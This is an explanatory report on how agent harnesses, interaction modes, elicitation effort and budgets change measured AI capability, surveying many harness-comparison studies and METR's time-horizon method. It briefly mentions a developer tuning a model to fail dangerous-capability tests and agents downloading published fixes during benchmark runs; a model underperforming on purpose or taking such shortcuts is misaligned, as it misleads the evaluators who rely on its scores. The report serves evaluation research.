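# How Scaffolding and Interaction Mode Change Measured AI Capability

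## What a capability score measures: the model, its harness and the person using it

A capability evaluation measures what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do by giving it a set of tasks, such as exam questions or software bugs to fix, and reporting the share it completes. The published score nearly always carries the name of a model, the trained network with fixed weights that takes in text or images and returns output. But a network cannot open a file or run a program by itself. Other software does that, and somebody decides how long the attempt may last and whether a person may help. The score therefore measures the combination of the model, the software around it, the budget of text and time, the division of work between person and model, and the task.

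The software around the model is its harness, also called a scaffold. It supplies the model's instructions and tools, manages the text the model receives, and controls when to retry or stop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that leaderboards credit the model with results that the model and harness produce together. In the paper's test on software repairs, changing the harness moved scores by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, while switching among three closely matched models moved them by 2.5 to 5.

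### The agent loop

An agent is a model working through a harness that lets it act. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex, the programming agent of the AI company OpenAI:

1. The harness builds the context, which is all the text the model will receive. In Codex this includes standing instructions, a list of tools with the format for calling each, a note of which folders the agent may write to, and the user's request.
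2. The model generates output from that text. The output is either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, for example a command to list the files in a folder.
3. If the output is a tool call, the harness executes it and adds the result to the context.
4. The harness sends the longer context back to the model, and the cycle repeats until a stopping rule applies. In Codex the ordinary rule is that the model returns a message with no further tool call. Evaluators usually add limits of their own. Zhang and colleagues allowed 50 steps per task and 120 seconds per step.

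The model only proposes actions, and nothing carries over from one call to the next unless the harness puts it back into the context. Zhang and colleagues write this as

aₜ ~ π( · | c(sₜ))

Here sₜ is the state of the run at step t, c is the harness's rule for turning that state into context, π is the model, and aₜ is the action sampled from the model. Changing c can change the actions even when π stays the same. For example, if the harness trims the line that names the faulty file from a long error report, the model has to choose its next action without that line.

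*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes the simplest version of the loop. Its main experiments left the weights of Google's PaLM-540B unchanged and put a few worked examples in the model's context, each built from thoughts, actions and observations. A thought is text that changes nothing outside the context. For question answering, the model could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer. The observation was whatever Wikipedia returned. Compared with the same model reasoning in text without tools, this small harness raised accuracy on a fact-checking test from 56.3% to 60.9%, but lowered it from 29.4% to 27.4% on questions that combine several facts. The researchers read a sample of the failures on the multi-fact questions and attributed 47% to reasoning errors, which included runs where the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions.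 Another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful.

Fuller harnesses add features to handle such failures. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, survey the common ones: retries after an error, stored plans and checkpoints, tests of intermediate results, and subagents, which are separate model runs that take over part of the work. Codex has a to-do list tool. It also shortens the context automatically once the conversation passes a set length, since a model can process only so much text in one call and an agent may make hundreds of tool calls. The fullest harness that Zhang and colleagues tested detects repeated action loops and can roll the run back to a saved state, which directly addresses the fault in ReAct.

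Tests differ widely in how much they let a model do. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) grades them on a scale that runs from text only, to a fixed set of tools, to open-ended tools such as a command line, to planning with memory that persists between interactions. It warns that a model that is safe when it can only write text may become unsafe once it has tools.

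### One task in three interaction modes

The harness determines what the model can do, and the interaction mode determines what is left for the person. For example, suppose an analyst needs to fix a script that reads twelve monthly rainfall files and prints the yearly average for each weather station. The script crashes because the September file separates its columns with semicolons, while the others use commas. A second fault causes no crash. One station entered −999 on days without a reading, and the script includes those values in the average as if they were rainfall.

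In chat, the analyst opens the files, copies the script and the error message into a window, and asks what is wrong. The model replies with a corrected script. The analyst saves it, runs it and reads the output. If the script crashes again, the analyst pastes in the new error message. The model never receives the rainfall files, so the −999 values reach it only if the analyst pastes in some rows or mentions that one average looks absurd. The analyst also decides when the work is finished.

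In synchronous pairing, the model works in the analyst's own editor through a harness. The model can read the files and propose an edit and a command to test it, and the analyst approves, alters or refuses each step before the harness runs anything. Either of them may catch an error. The model might spot the semicolons from the crash report, while the analyst, who remembers that the station was out of order in February, recognises −999 as a code for a missing reading. The analyst still decides when the job is finished.

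For an autonomous run, the analyst writes one instruction and leaves. The model reads the files, the harness runs each version of the script, and the results go back to the model without human review. During the run, an error is found only if the model checks for it or a test in the harness catches it. A poor run might drop the September file and stop once the script finishes without an error, while a careful one would compare the averages with the raw data and find the −999 values. The run ends when the model returns its final message or the budget runs out, and the analyst then decides whether to check the result.

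Behaviour that suits chat can make an autonomous run fail. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists failures in which the model assumes that a human is carrying out part of the task, waits for approval, or does some of the work and suggests that someone else complete it. METR classes these failures as spurious because a little training or a small change to the harness would remove them. It advises evaluators either to fix them and rerun the task or to count the run as a success. It treats faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept as a real failure, which stays in the score. METR described the scheme as informed guesswork that it had not confirmed by experiment, and evaluators who apply it have some discretion over the final score.

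### The score as a function

A capability score can be written with everything it depends on:

S(model, harness, budget, mode, task)

The budget covers steps, hours and the tokens (word pieces) that the model may process or produce. The task includes its grading rule. If the mode involves people, the description has to include who they are, since a programmer and a novice would repair the rainfall script at different rates with the same chat window. Because output varies from run to run, S is an average over attempts. Zhang and colleagues use a shorter form, B(M, H), for the score of model M under harness H on a given benchmark.

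A difference between two published scores reflects a difference between the models only if the other inputs match, and often nobody has checked that they do. Mullen and Gunderman of Google write in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (2026) that developers new to harness engineering see a benchmark score move by a few points and don't know why. *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, from the software company Arize, describes one such case, in which a newer model seemed to have improved at querying a database. The newer model tended to cap the number of rows its queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Once an engineer fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared.

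The word "harness" can refer to two different systems, and a fault in either can change the score. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the agent harness, through which the model acts, from the evaluation harness, which sets the tasks, records the runs and grades them.

### Uplift, and why an autonomous score does not fix it

Many decisions about AI turn on what people can do with a model, and for that the usual measure is uplift: the change in what people achieve when they have access to AI. For an outcome Y, such as whether a participant completes a task,

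uplift = average Y with AI − average Y without AI

Researchers estimate how much an AI changes people's performance by randomly assigning them to work with the AI or to a control group that works without it, often with ordinary internet access. The estimate can be negative, meaning that people did worse with the AI.

The meaning of "uplift" is not settled. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI access, that the UK's AI Safety Institute tied uplift studies to harmful tasks by bad actors, and that OpenAI has used the word for differences between model versions, with no human participants. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift as a ratio, while the formula above uses a difference. The two measures can rank the same results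 differently. A rise from 2% to 10% is a ratio of 5 and a difference of 8 points, while a rise from 50% to 90% is a ratio of 1.8 and a difference of 40 points. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning of a new capability. In a small trial, though, the absence of successes in the control group may be due to chance.

When measuring uplift, the choice of outcome needs as much care as the arithmetic. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five researchers tried to reproduce the computations in 20 scientific papers, and they finished faster and recovered better from obstacles when they worked with an agent. These are gains in speed and persistence, but the study had no answer key, so it could not measure uplift in correctness. The researchers were also coauthors of the study and knew which sessions included the AI.

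It is tempting to read uplift straight off an autonomous score. If the model alone completes 80% of tasks and people alone complete 50%, access ought to be worth 30 points. To see what this assumes, let a be the chance that the model's output is correct when a person is using it, k the chance that the person keeps a correct output, and r the chance that the person gets to the right result in spite of a wrong one. Success with AI is then

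a × k + (1 − a) × r

The 30-point answer is correct only if a equals the autonomous score, k is 1 and r is 0, which means that people hand over the task and accept whatever comes back.

If users leave out details, so that a falls to 0.5, and they keep 90% of correct outputs and rescue 20% of wrong ones, they succeed 55% of the time, an uplift of 5 points. If they instead pass on everything the model needs (a = 0.8), keep 95% of correct outputs and rescue half of the wrong ones, they succeed 86% of the time, an uplift of 36 points. The model and its autonomous score are the same in both cases.

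*ChatBench* (2025) provides direct evidence that a and k fall short in practice. It examined more than 300 conversations in which users ended up with wrong answers to questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 attempts on its own. In 36% of these conversations the model gave the correct answer but the user submitted something else, in 43% it gave no clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one. The user's first real message was usually not a close copy of the test question, which suggests that the change of prompt was the main cause. Because the analysis covers only failed conversations, the percentages show how interaction goes wrong but not how often. GPT-4o is also an old model by now. Information can also go missing for more practical reasons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, notes that participants in laboratory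 trials may not know they can upload pictures of their experiment to a chat window.

Vaccaro and colleagues therefore ask researchers to test people alone with ordinary tools, the AI alone, and people with the AI in every study. The AI-alone condition separates uplift from what they call synergy, where people with the AI outperform both people alone and the AI alone. The users who reached 55% in the example had uplift without synergy, because they beat the 50% they scored without the model but would have done better by letting it work alone.

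### Best performance and typical performance

Even the AI-alone score depends on how hard the evaluator tries to bring out the model's best performance, whether by changing the prompts, tools, harness or budget, or by training the model further. This effort is called elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as giving the model a command line, generating several answers and choosing the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times the compute would have.

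For dangerous capabilities, METR aims to measure what a model could do after a plausible amount of further enhancement. Someone might steal the model and retrain it, or thousands of users might try different prompts until one works. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the tasks in the test. In all of these cases, a casual test would give false reassurance. A company deciding whether to give a model to its accountants instead needs to know how well the model performs in everyday work with ordinary prompts.

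An agent's score can depend heavily on whether the measure requires one success in several attempts or success in all of them. If an agent succeeds on 75% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries and a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. Anthropic recommends the first measure where one success is enough and the second where customers expect the same result every time. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, makes a similar distinction between harnesses. It considers a standard harness good enough for comparing models, but says that assessing the frontier of capability requires leading products such as Claude Code.

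A capability score also depends on how well the person uses the model. Most of the practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* thought that participants in a study of maximum capability should have AI training or already know the tools. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and the computing power they can afford. The European Union's AI Code of Practice, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires developers who sign it to minimise under-elicitation and also to match the abilities of likely misusers and the expected context of use. These requirements can conflict when the likely misuser is a novice with a chat subscription, because the strongest elicitation available may be a multi-agent harness that the novice could not build.

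## Experiments that change the harness and keep the model

The most direct way to measure what a harness contributes is to run one model on the same tasks through several harnesses and compare the scores. Researchers published many such experiments in 2026, and the results seem to contradict each other. In some, changing the harness moved a model's score by more than 40 percentage points, while in others, swapping one well-known programming agent for another changed the score no more than rerunning the same agent did. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the studies compared and how many times they ran each combination of model and harness, though a few large effects remain after accounting for these differences.

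### Large differences

Starace (2026, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*) ran five models through three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace registered the hypotheses before collecting data. One harness was the plain ReAct loop of thoughts, actions and observations. In the planner-actor-rater harness, separate roles break the task into parts, carry them out with tools, and review progress. In the planner-then-executor harness, the model writes a plan without tools, and a fresh run then follows it. The design called for each combination of model and harness to attempt 53 easier and 86 harder questions three times each.

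Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had the widest gap, answering 56% of the harder questions correctly with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater. This 28-point gap excludes attempts that crashed because the test software could not read an error code from Anthropic's service. Most of the crashes occurred in the two planning harnesses, and counting them as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points. The true gap is probably between these two values, because counting the crashes penalises the planning harnesses for a bug unrelated to planning, while excluding them may remove questions that required fetching a web page, which could be harder than the rest.

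The tools also differed. Starace had meant to give every harness the same set, but the ReAct runs kept their default tools, which included an interactive browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. The 28 points therefore reflect the effects of both the loop and the tools. The two planning harnesses shared their tools, so comparing them better isolates the effect of the loop. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75% on the harder questions with planner-actor-rater and 86% with planner-then-executor, though the intervals around those scores overlap. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Anthropic model in the study, scored only 23% on the easier questions with planner-then-executor, well below its score with either of the other harnesses.

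The gap was larger on CORE-Bench Hard, where the agent receives the code and data behind a scientific paper and must get the code running and answer questions about the results. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, published in December 2025, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. CORE-Agent is the harness of the team that reported the scores, which runs many models through standard harnesses for its Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 18 points from the same switch, while the older Opus 4.1 lost 9. The leaderboard page for *CORE-Bench Hard* lists one run for each of these results.

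The 36-point gap for Opus 4.5 shrank after the researchers corrected the benchmark, in which they found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that allowed shortcuts. On the corrected version, which has 39 tasks, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* reports that Opus 4.5 scored 90% with Claude Code and 82% with CORE-Agent. That is a difference of three tasks, and only the Claude Code run used extended reasoning. The gap was much larger for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which solved 37 tasks in Codex and only 20 in CORE-Agent at the same reasoning setting. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 in CORE-Agent, so the same harness produced both the best and the worst score in the comparison, and its results with Claude models were a poor guide to its result with GPT-5.4.

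*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) also found that harnesses designed for one benchmark usually scored higher than a general-purpose harness running the same models. They did so in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and in 11 of 12 on a short version of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The general-purpose harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboard's data and found that, after they allowed for cost and benchmark, the harness explained more of the variation in scores than the model did. In some cases one harness reached the same accuracy as another for about a hundredth of the cost. These comparisons depend heavily on which general-purpose harness served as the baseline, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that a harness tuned to one benchmark may do worse elsewhere.

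Public leaderboards show spreads of similar size. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, Guo and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.4% with Google's Gemini CLI and 80.2% with a harness called TongAgents. But different teams submitted those entries and may have put very different amounts of effort into them.

The largest difference in the literature came from how the agent submitted its work. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han et al., 2026) connected OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent harness, to 350 software repair tasks. With a minimal connection, the model GLM 5.1 had to write its changes as a patch, a text file that lists each changed line with its position and surrounding lines. A wrong line number can make a patch unusable. In this setup, 69.1% of the patches failed to apply, and the score was 19.3%. With the full connection, the model edited the files directly and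 the test software generated the patch from those edits. Fewer than 1.5% of patches then failed to apply, and the score rose to 71.2%. An earlier version of the paper gave scores of 19.1% and 73.4%, which still circulate.

Only about 31% of the patches in the minimal setup applied. Since 19.3% of all patches solved the problem, roughly 62% of those that applied did so, compared with about 72% with the full connection. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the patches that applied in the minimal setup may have been shorter and easier, but the model could clearly repair far more software than its 19.3% score indicated.

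Zheng and colleagues then compared seven harnesses, all fully connected. With Qwen 3.6-flash, scores ranged from 38.5% for GenericAgent, a harness designed to save tokens, to 62.8% for Hermes Agent. With each of the other two models, the best and worst harnesses were about 10 points apart. Each score is an average over three runs of 350 tasks, so chance cannot account for the 24-point gap with Qwen. GenericAgent was cheaper to run with Qwen, at $39 against $104 for Hermes Agent.

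### Small differences

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) reran the same model in the same harness on the same tasks to measure how much results varied between identical runs, a control that most earlier studies lacked. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode (an open-source programming agent) and mini-SWE-agent (a minimal harness that gives the model little more than a command line). The main comparisons used two sets of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the 45 hardest and a separate pool of 445.

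On the 45 hard tasks, a median of 13% of tasks changed outcome between two identical runs. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%. The best-scoring harness varied by model, and the three harnesses' average scores across all seven models were within 1.5 points of one another. On the larger pool, the average scores of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across four models differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. These two harnesses send the most and the least text with each step, so their scores should have differed more if elaborate instructions generally helped.

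Comparing runs also kept Liu and Han from reporting a false harness effect. In their second run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger pool, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. In the first run, the three harnesses had scored within 0.2 points of one another.

Costs varied more than scores, though again it depended on the model. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, the most expensive harness cost 8% more per attempt than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, it cost three to four times as much and brought no detectable gain in tasks solved. Part of the difference comes from the text a harness sends with every step, which was 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But a harness that sends little text per step can still be expensive if the model takes more steps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps per task in mini-SWE-agent and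 104 in Claude Code, and because the conversation grew with each step, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens despite having the shortest instructions.

Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, tested the common assumption that a model does best in its own vendor's harness by comparing vendor harnesses with deepagents, which works with models from any vendor. The 80 programming tasks were either private or too recent for the models to have seen in training. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of the tasks in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents. The study did not find an average advantage for either kind of harness, but the 95% interval for the Opus difference runs from −10.0 to +7.5 points, so it does not show that the harnesses are equal.

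The Opus result depends on a scoring decision. Arjmandi stopped every run after 20 minutes and graded whatever patch existed at that point. With deepagents, 32 of the 160 Opus runs hit the limit, and 11 of those had already produced a correct patch. An early plan for the study had counted every timeout as a failure. Under that rule, deepagents would have fallen to about 43%, and Anthropic's harness would have led by nearly 6 points.

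Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models through each of three open-source harnesses once, on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. For the same model, pass rates differed between harnesses by 0 to 8 points. The paper's breakdown of failures implies slightly fewer solved tasks than its pass rates do, which would put the largest gap at 10 points. The type of failure depended more on the harness than on the model. With Goose, most failures were reasoning errors after which the agent stopped. OpenHands more often submitted a wrong solution or ran out of turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time.

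The result that drew most attention was that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. That ratio is probably too high. Goose's reported total with the model Qwen 3.6 Plus works out at roughly 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 for each of about 18 turns. An agent normally resends its instructions and history at every turn, and even mini-SWE-agent's instructions take up 800 tokens. Goose's count therefore seems to leave out much of the resent text, and Vats and Golev themselves mention differences in token accounting as a possible factor. Arjmandi's study had a similar problem. Its first version counted reused text twice for deepagents and reported that deepagents cost up to 2.6 times as much per solved task as the vendor's harness. The corrected estimates are 1.3 to 1.6 times for Opus and 1.2 times for GPT-5.5.

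### How much a 50-task score varies by chance

Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 50 tasks. The standard deviation of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points. About 95% of such scores would fall between 36% and 64%, which matches the interval that Vats and Golev give for their harnesses that scored 50%.

Two harnesses are easier to compare when they attempt the same 50 tasks, because an easy task is easy for both. Only tasks with different outcomes affect the gap. If 13% of tasks change outcome between identical runs, as Liu and Han found on their hard set, about 6.5 of the 50 will differ. Each is equally likely to favour either run, so the difference in tasks solved has a standard deviation of √6.5, or about 2.5 tasks (5 percentage points). Two runs of the same setup would differ by more than 5 points about a third of the time, and a 10-point difference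 would be unusual but not remarkable.

By this measure, chance could easily explain the 8-point gap on Terminal-Bench Pro but not GPT-5.4's 17-task gap on CORE-Bench. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on their 45 hard tasks would detect a true 13-point difference only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a 5-point difference 80% of the time.

| Study | Tasks | Runs of each combination | Largest gap within one model |
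|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 350 | 3 | 52 points with a minimal connection, 24 between fully connected harnesses |
| *Life After Benchmark Saturation* | 39 | 1 | 44 points |
| Starace | 53 and 86 | 3 | 28 points, or 23 with crashes counted as failures |
| Liu and Han | 45 and 445 | 1 to 3 | 14 points on 45 tasks, 9 on 445 |
| Vats and Golev | 50 | 1 | 8 points |
| Arjmandi | 80 | 2 | 1 point |

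Small samples cannot be the whole explanation, because one of the largest gaps comes from the study with the most runs. The studies also compared different kinds of harness. Those with small gaps mostly used mature programming agents on the kind of work developers built them for. Those with large gaps included a harness with a faulty connection, one designed to use fewer tokens, a research harness paired with an unfamiliar model, and a bare loop with different tools.

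### What makes a harness matter

When researchers have traced a large harness effect to its cause, the cause has often been mundane. The clearest case in Liu and Han's data is Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on the larger pool. The model's responses sometimes exceeded the maximum length. Claude Code then prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not, a difference that would not have shown up with a model that writes shorter responses. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended with a cut-off response, and 33 of them failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit on the 73 tasks where responses had exceeded it, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which fits this explanation but is not conclusive.

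Faults in the test environment can lower scores too. Kapoor and colleagues found that on three benchmarks, agents had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in about 40% of the tasks they failed. Other faults raise scores. The same researchers had to discard a customer-service harness because its built-in examples included actual test questions. Zheng and colleagues found that many of their tasks came with the project's later history, including the official fix. When they removed that history, the score of Claude Opus 4.7 fell by 8 points. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of their attempts. If one harness gives a model easier access to the answers than another does, a comparison of the two will make the first harness look better than it is.

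Long tasks can overfill the model's context. mini-SWE-agent doesn't shorten the conversation, and with Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of the 45 hard tasks ended because the history no longer fitted. In the other two harnesses, which summarise old material, at most one task ended this way. The effect on the score was small, because the model also failed most of those 11 tasks in the other harnesses. Liu and Han cite an experiment with a much tighter context limit of 20,000 tokens, in which better context management nearly doubled a small model's score.

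Shortening the context can also hurt performance. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) added features to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and tested them on ProgramBench, where an agent writes a whole program from scratch to reproduce the behaviour of an existing one. Context compression cut the number of tokens by more than half, but it lowered the scores of the two models tested by 4.9 and 3.9 points. The researchers think it discarded requirements and debugging details that the model needed later. Dedicated tools for reading and editing files added 4.6 and 3.5 points. Subagents with jobs specific to the benchmark, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, added 5.9 and 4.5 points, while subagents with generic roles such as "architecture design" made the results worse.

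The type of task can reverse the ranking of two harnesses. In Arjmandi's study, the near-tie for Claude Opus 4.8 was an average of two opposite results. Anthropic's harness was 9.0 points behind deepagents on 61 tasks from real code repositories and 23.7 points ahead on 19 programming-contest problems. Shuffling the task labels produced a pattern this strong only 3 times in 1,000. But Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, and the contest lead amounts to four or five problems, so another study would have to confirm the reversal. GPT-5.5 solved every contest problem in both harnesses, so its results showed no such reversal.

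Training may also matter, because a company can train its model inside its own harness. The leaderboard team suggested this as one reason why Opus 4.5 did so well in Claude Code. There is good evidence that models can specialise in this way. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when they moved to another. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes training the same model inside different harnesses by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The model gained 22.6 points in OpenAI's Codex but only 0.6 in Qwen Code, the harness from its own developer. One reading is that it had already learned to work in Qwen Code, so it had little left to gain.

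For the leading commercial models, though, the advantage of using the developer's own harness looks small. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger pool, Claude Code led by about 2 points, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A DeepSeek model did no better in DeepSeek's own harness than in the three outside harnesses, and METR (2026) found that neither Claude Code nor Codex outperformed METR's default harnesses in measurements of how long a task a model can complete. Specialised training seems to hurt most when a narrowly trained model is given unfamiliar tools. This could explain GPT-5.4's poor result in CORE-Agent, but nobody has tested that.

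### Do stronger models need less harness?

Elaborate harnesses might add less as models improve, because a capable model can plan, check its work and recover from errors without being told to. The problem of harness effects would then gradually disappear without intervention.

Hu and colleagues ran each of five Qwen and five DeepSeek models of increasing strength in two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On 300 software repairs from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead shrank from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode barely helped the oldest, helped the middle ones more, and had almost no lead with the newest, at 34.3% against 33.7%. The researchers suggest that a complex harness adds little when a model is too weak to use it or strong enough to do without it.

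The paper reports no reruns, which weakens the Qwen trend as evidence. If 13% of the tasks would change outcome by chance, each measured lead has a standard deviation of about 2 points, and the difference between two leads has a standard deviation of about 3. The lead shrank by 3.3 points, or about one standard deviation. The steady decline across five models makes the trend more believable, but a rerun could easily alter it.

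Hu and colleagues also point to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, where the OpenHands harness beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 percentage points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. Some shrinkage is inevitable because a better model leaves fewer failures to fix. Dividing each gain by mini-SWE-agent's failure rate adjusts for this. OpenHands' adjusted gain still fell, from 29% to 16%. The adjusted gain for a leaderboard entry labelled "Tools" was 22% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 21% with Claude 4 Sonnet, so most of that entry's apparent decline came from the smaller room for improvement.

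Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern on larger and more open-ended work. On ProgramBench, only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent. On the full set of 200 tasks, OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 51.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1 to 52.5. The researchers' own harness, which combined all the features they had tested separately, achieved most of the same gain.

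Their records suggest that the fuller harness helped by correcting too much exploration in one task and too little in another. In the first, the agent had to recreate jq, a tool for processing data files. With mini-SWE-agent, the model ran the original program 133 times to study its behaviour, and its own version passed 25% of the tests. With the fuller harness, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. In the second task, recreating a calendar program, the model looked at the original only 3 times with mini-SWE-agent and 45 times with the fuller harness, and its score rose from 62% to 75%. The researchers picked these two examples to illustrate the point, but both show a strong model failing because it managed its effort poorly, which a harness can improve.

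Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the harness. With crashed attempts excluded, the prediction held for the three Anthropic models on the easier GAIA questions, where the gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for the mid-sized Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest model, Opus, gained the most from a better harness. That ranking changes if crashes count as failures, which makes the gaps 20, 10 and 14 points. The unequal tools also affect all of these figures, so the safer conclusion is that the gap did not shrink steadily with model strength on the harder questions. The gap also varied among leading models from different companies. With crashes counted as failures, it was 17 points on the harder questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5.

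Other results conflict on whether weaker models are more sensitive to the harness. Zheng and colleagues found the widest gap with the weakest of their three models, and *Finding the Right Fit* cites a separate benchmark on which weaker models were more sensitive. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), as Liu and Han summarise it, found that capable models do as well with only a command line as with a fuller set of tools, and at lower cost. But GPT-5.4 was among the strongest models tested on CORE-Bench and had the largest gap.

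The harness's effect seems to depend on how hard the task is for the model. A model succeeds at tasks well within its reach in almost any working harness. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored between 93% and 95% in all three harnesses on the larger SWE-bench pool. When a task is at the edge of the model's ability, the harness can determine whether it succeeds, if the model is good enough to use what the harness offers. Harness effects should therefore shrink on any fixed benchmark as models improve, and may return when evaluators replace it with a harder one.

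## Long unattended runs: how budgets and time limits move the score

Harder benchmarks mostly contain longer tasks, and on a long task the budget can determine the result regardless of the harness. If an agent needs 30 million tokens to finish, it will fail every attempt under a limit of 10 million. Evaluators who study this need a measure of task length, and the most widely used is METR's, which is based on how long the task takes a skilled person.

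### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this is a measure of difficulty, not of how long an agent can keep working, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

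METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on each task. It asks them to work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take 1, 2 and 4 hours, for example, the length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or the time someone took while checking the task. The people it hires have no background knowledge of the task, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new employee or a contractor two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

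The agent then attempts each task six times, up to a limit on tokens and time. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the successes and failures:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, P(t) is the agent's chance of success, β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P(t) is one half.

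Suppose an agent completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall from 4 to 1 to 1 to 4, a factor of 16, over four doublings of task length, so the odds halve with each doubling (β ≈ 0.69). They are 2 to 1 at one hour and even at two hours, so the 50% time horizon is two hours. The 80% time horizon is only half an hour. Real models show a similar drop. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR put the 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes and the 80% horizon at about 30 minutes.

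The formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for the model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rose steadily with task length outside that range. A model whose horizon goes from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

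### Current values, and where the task suite runs out

METR's latest figures, published in November, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a press report that gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a horizon of about a work week. This longer horizon may refer to a different mix of tasks.

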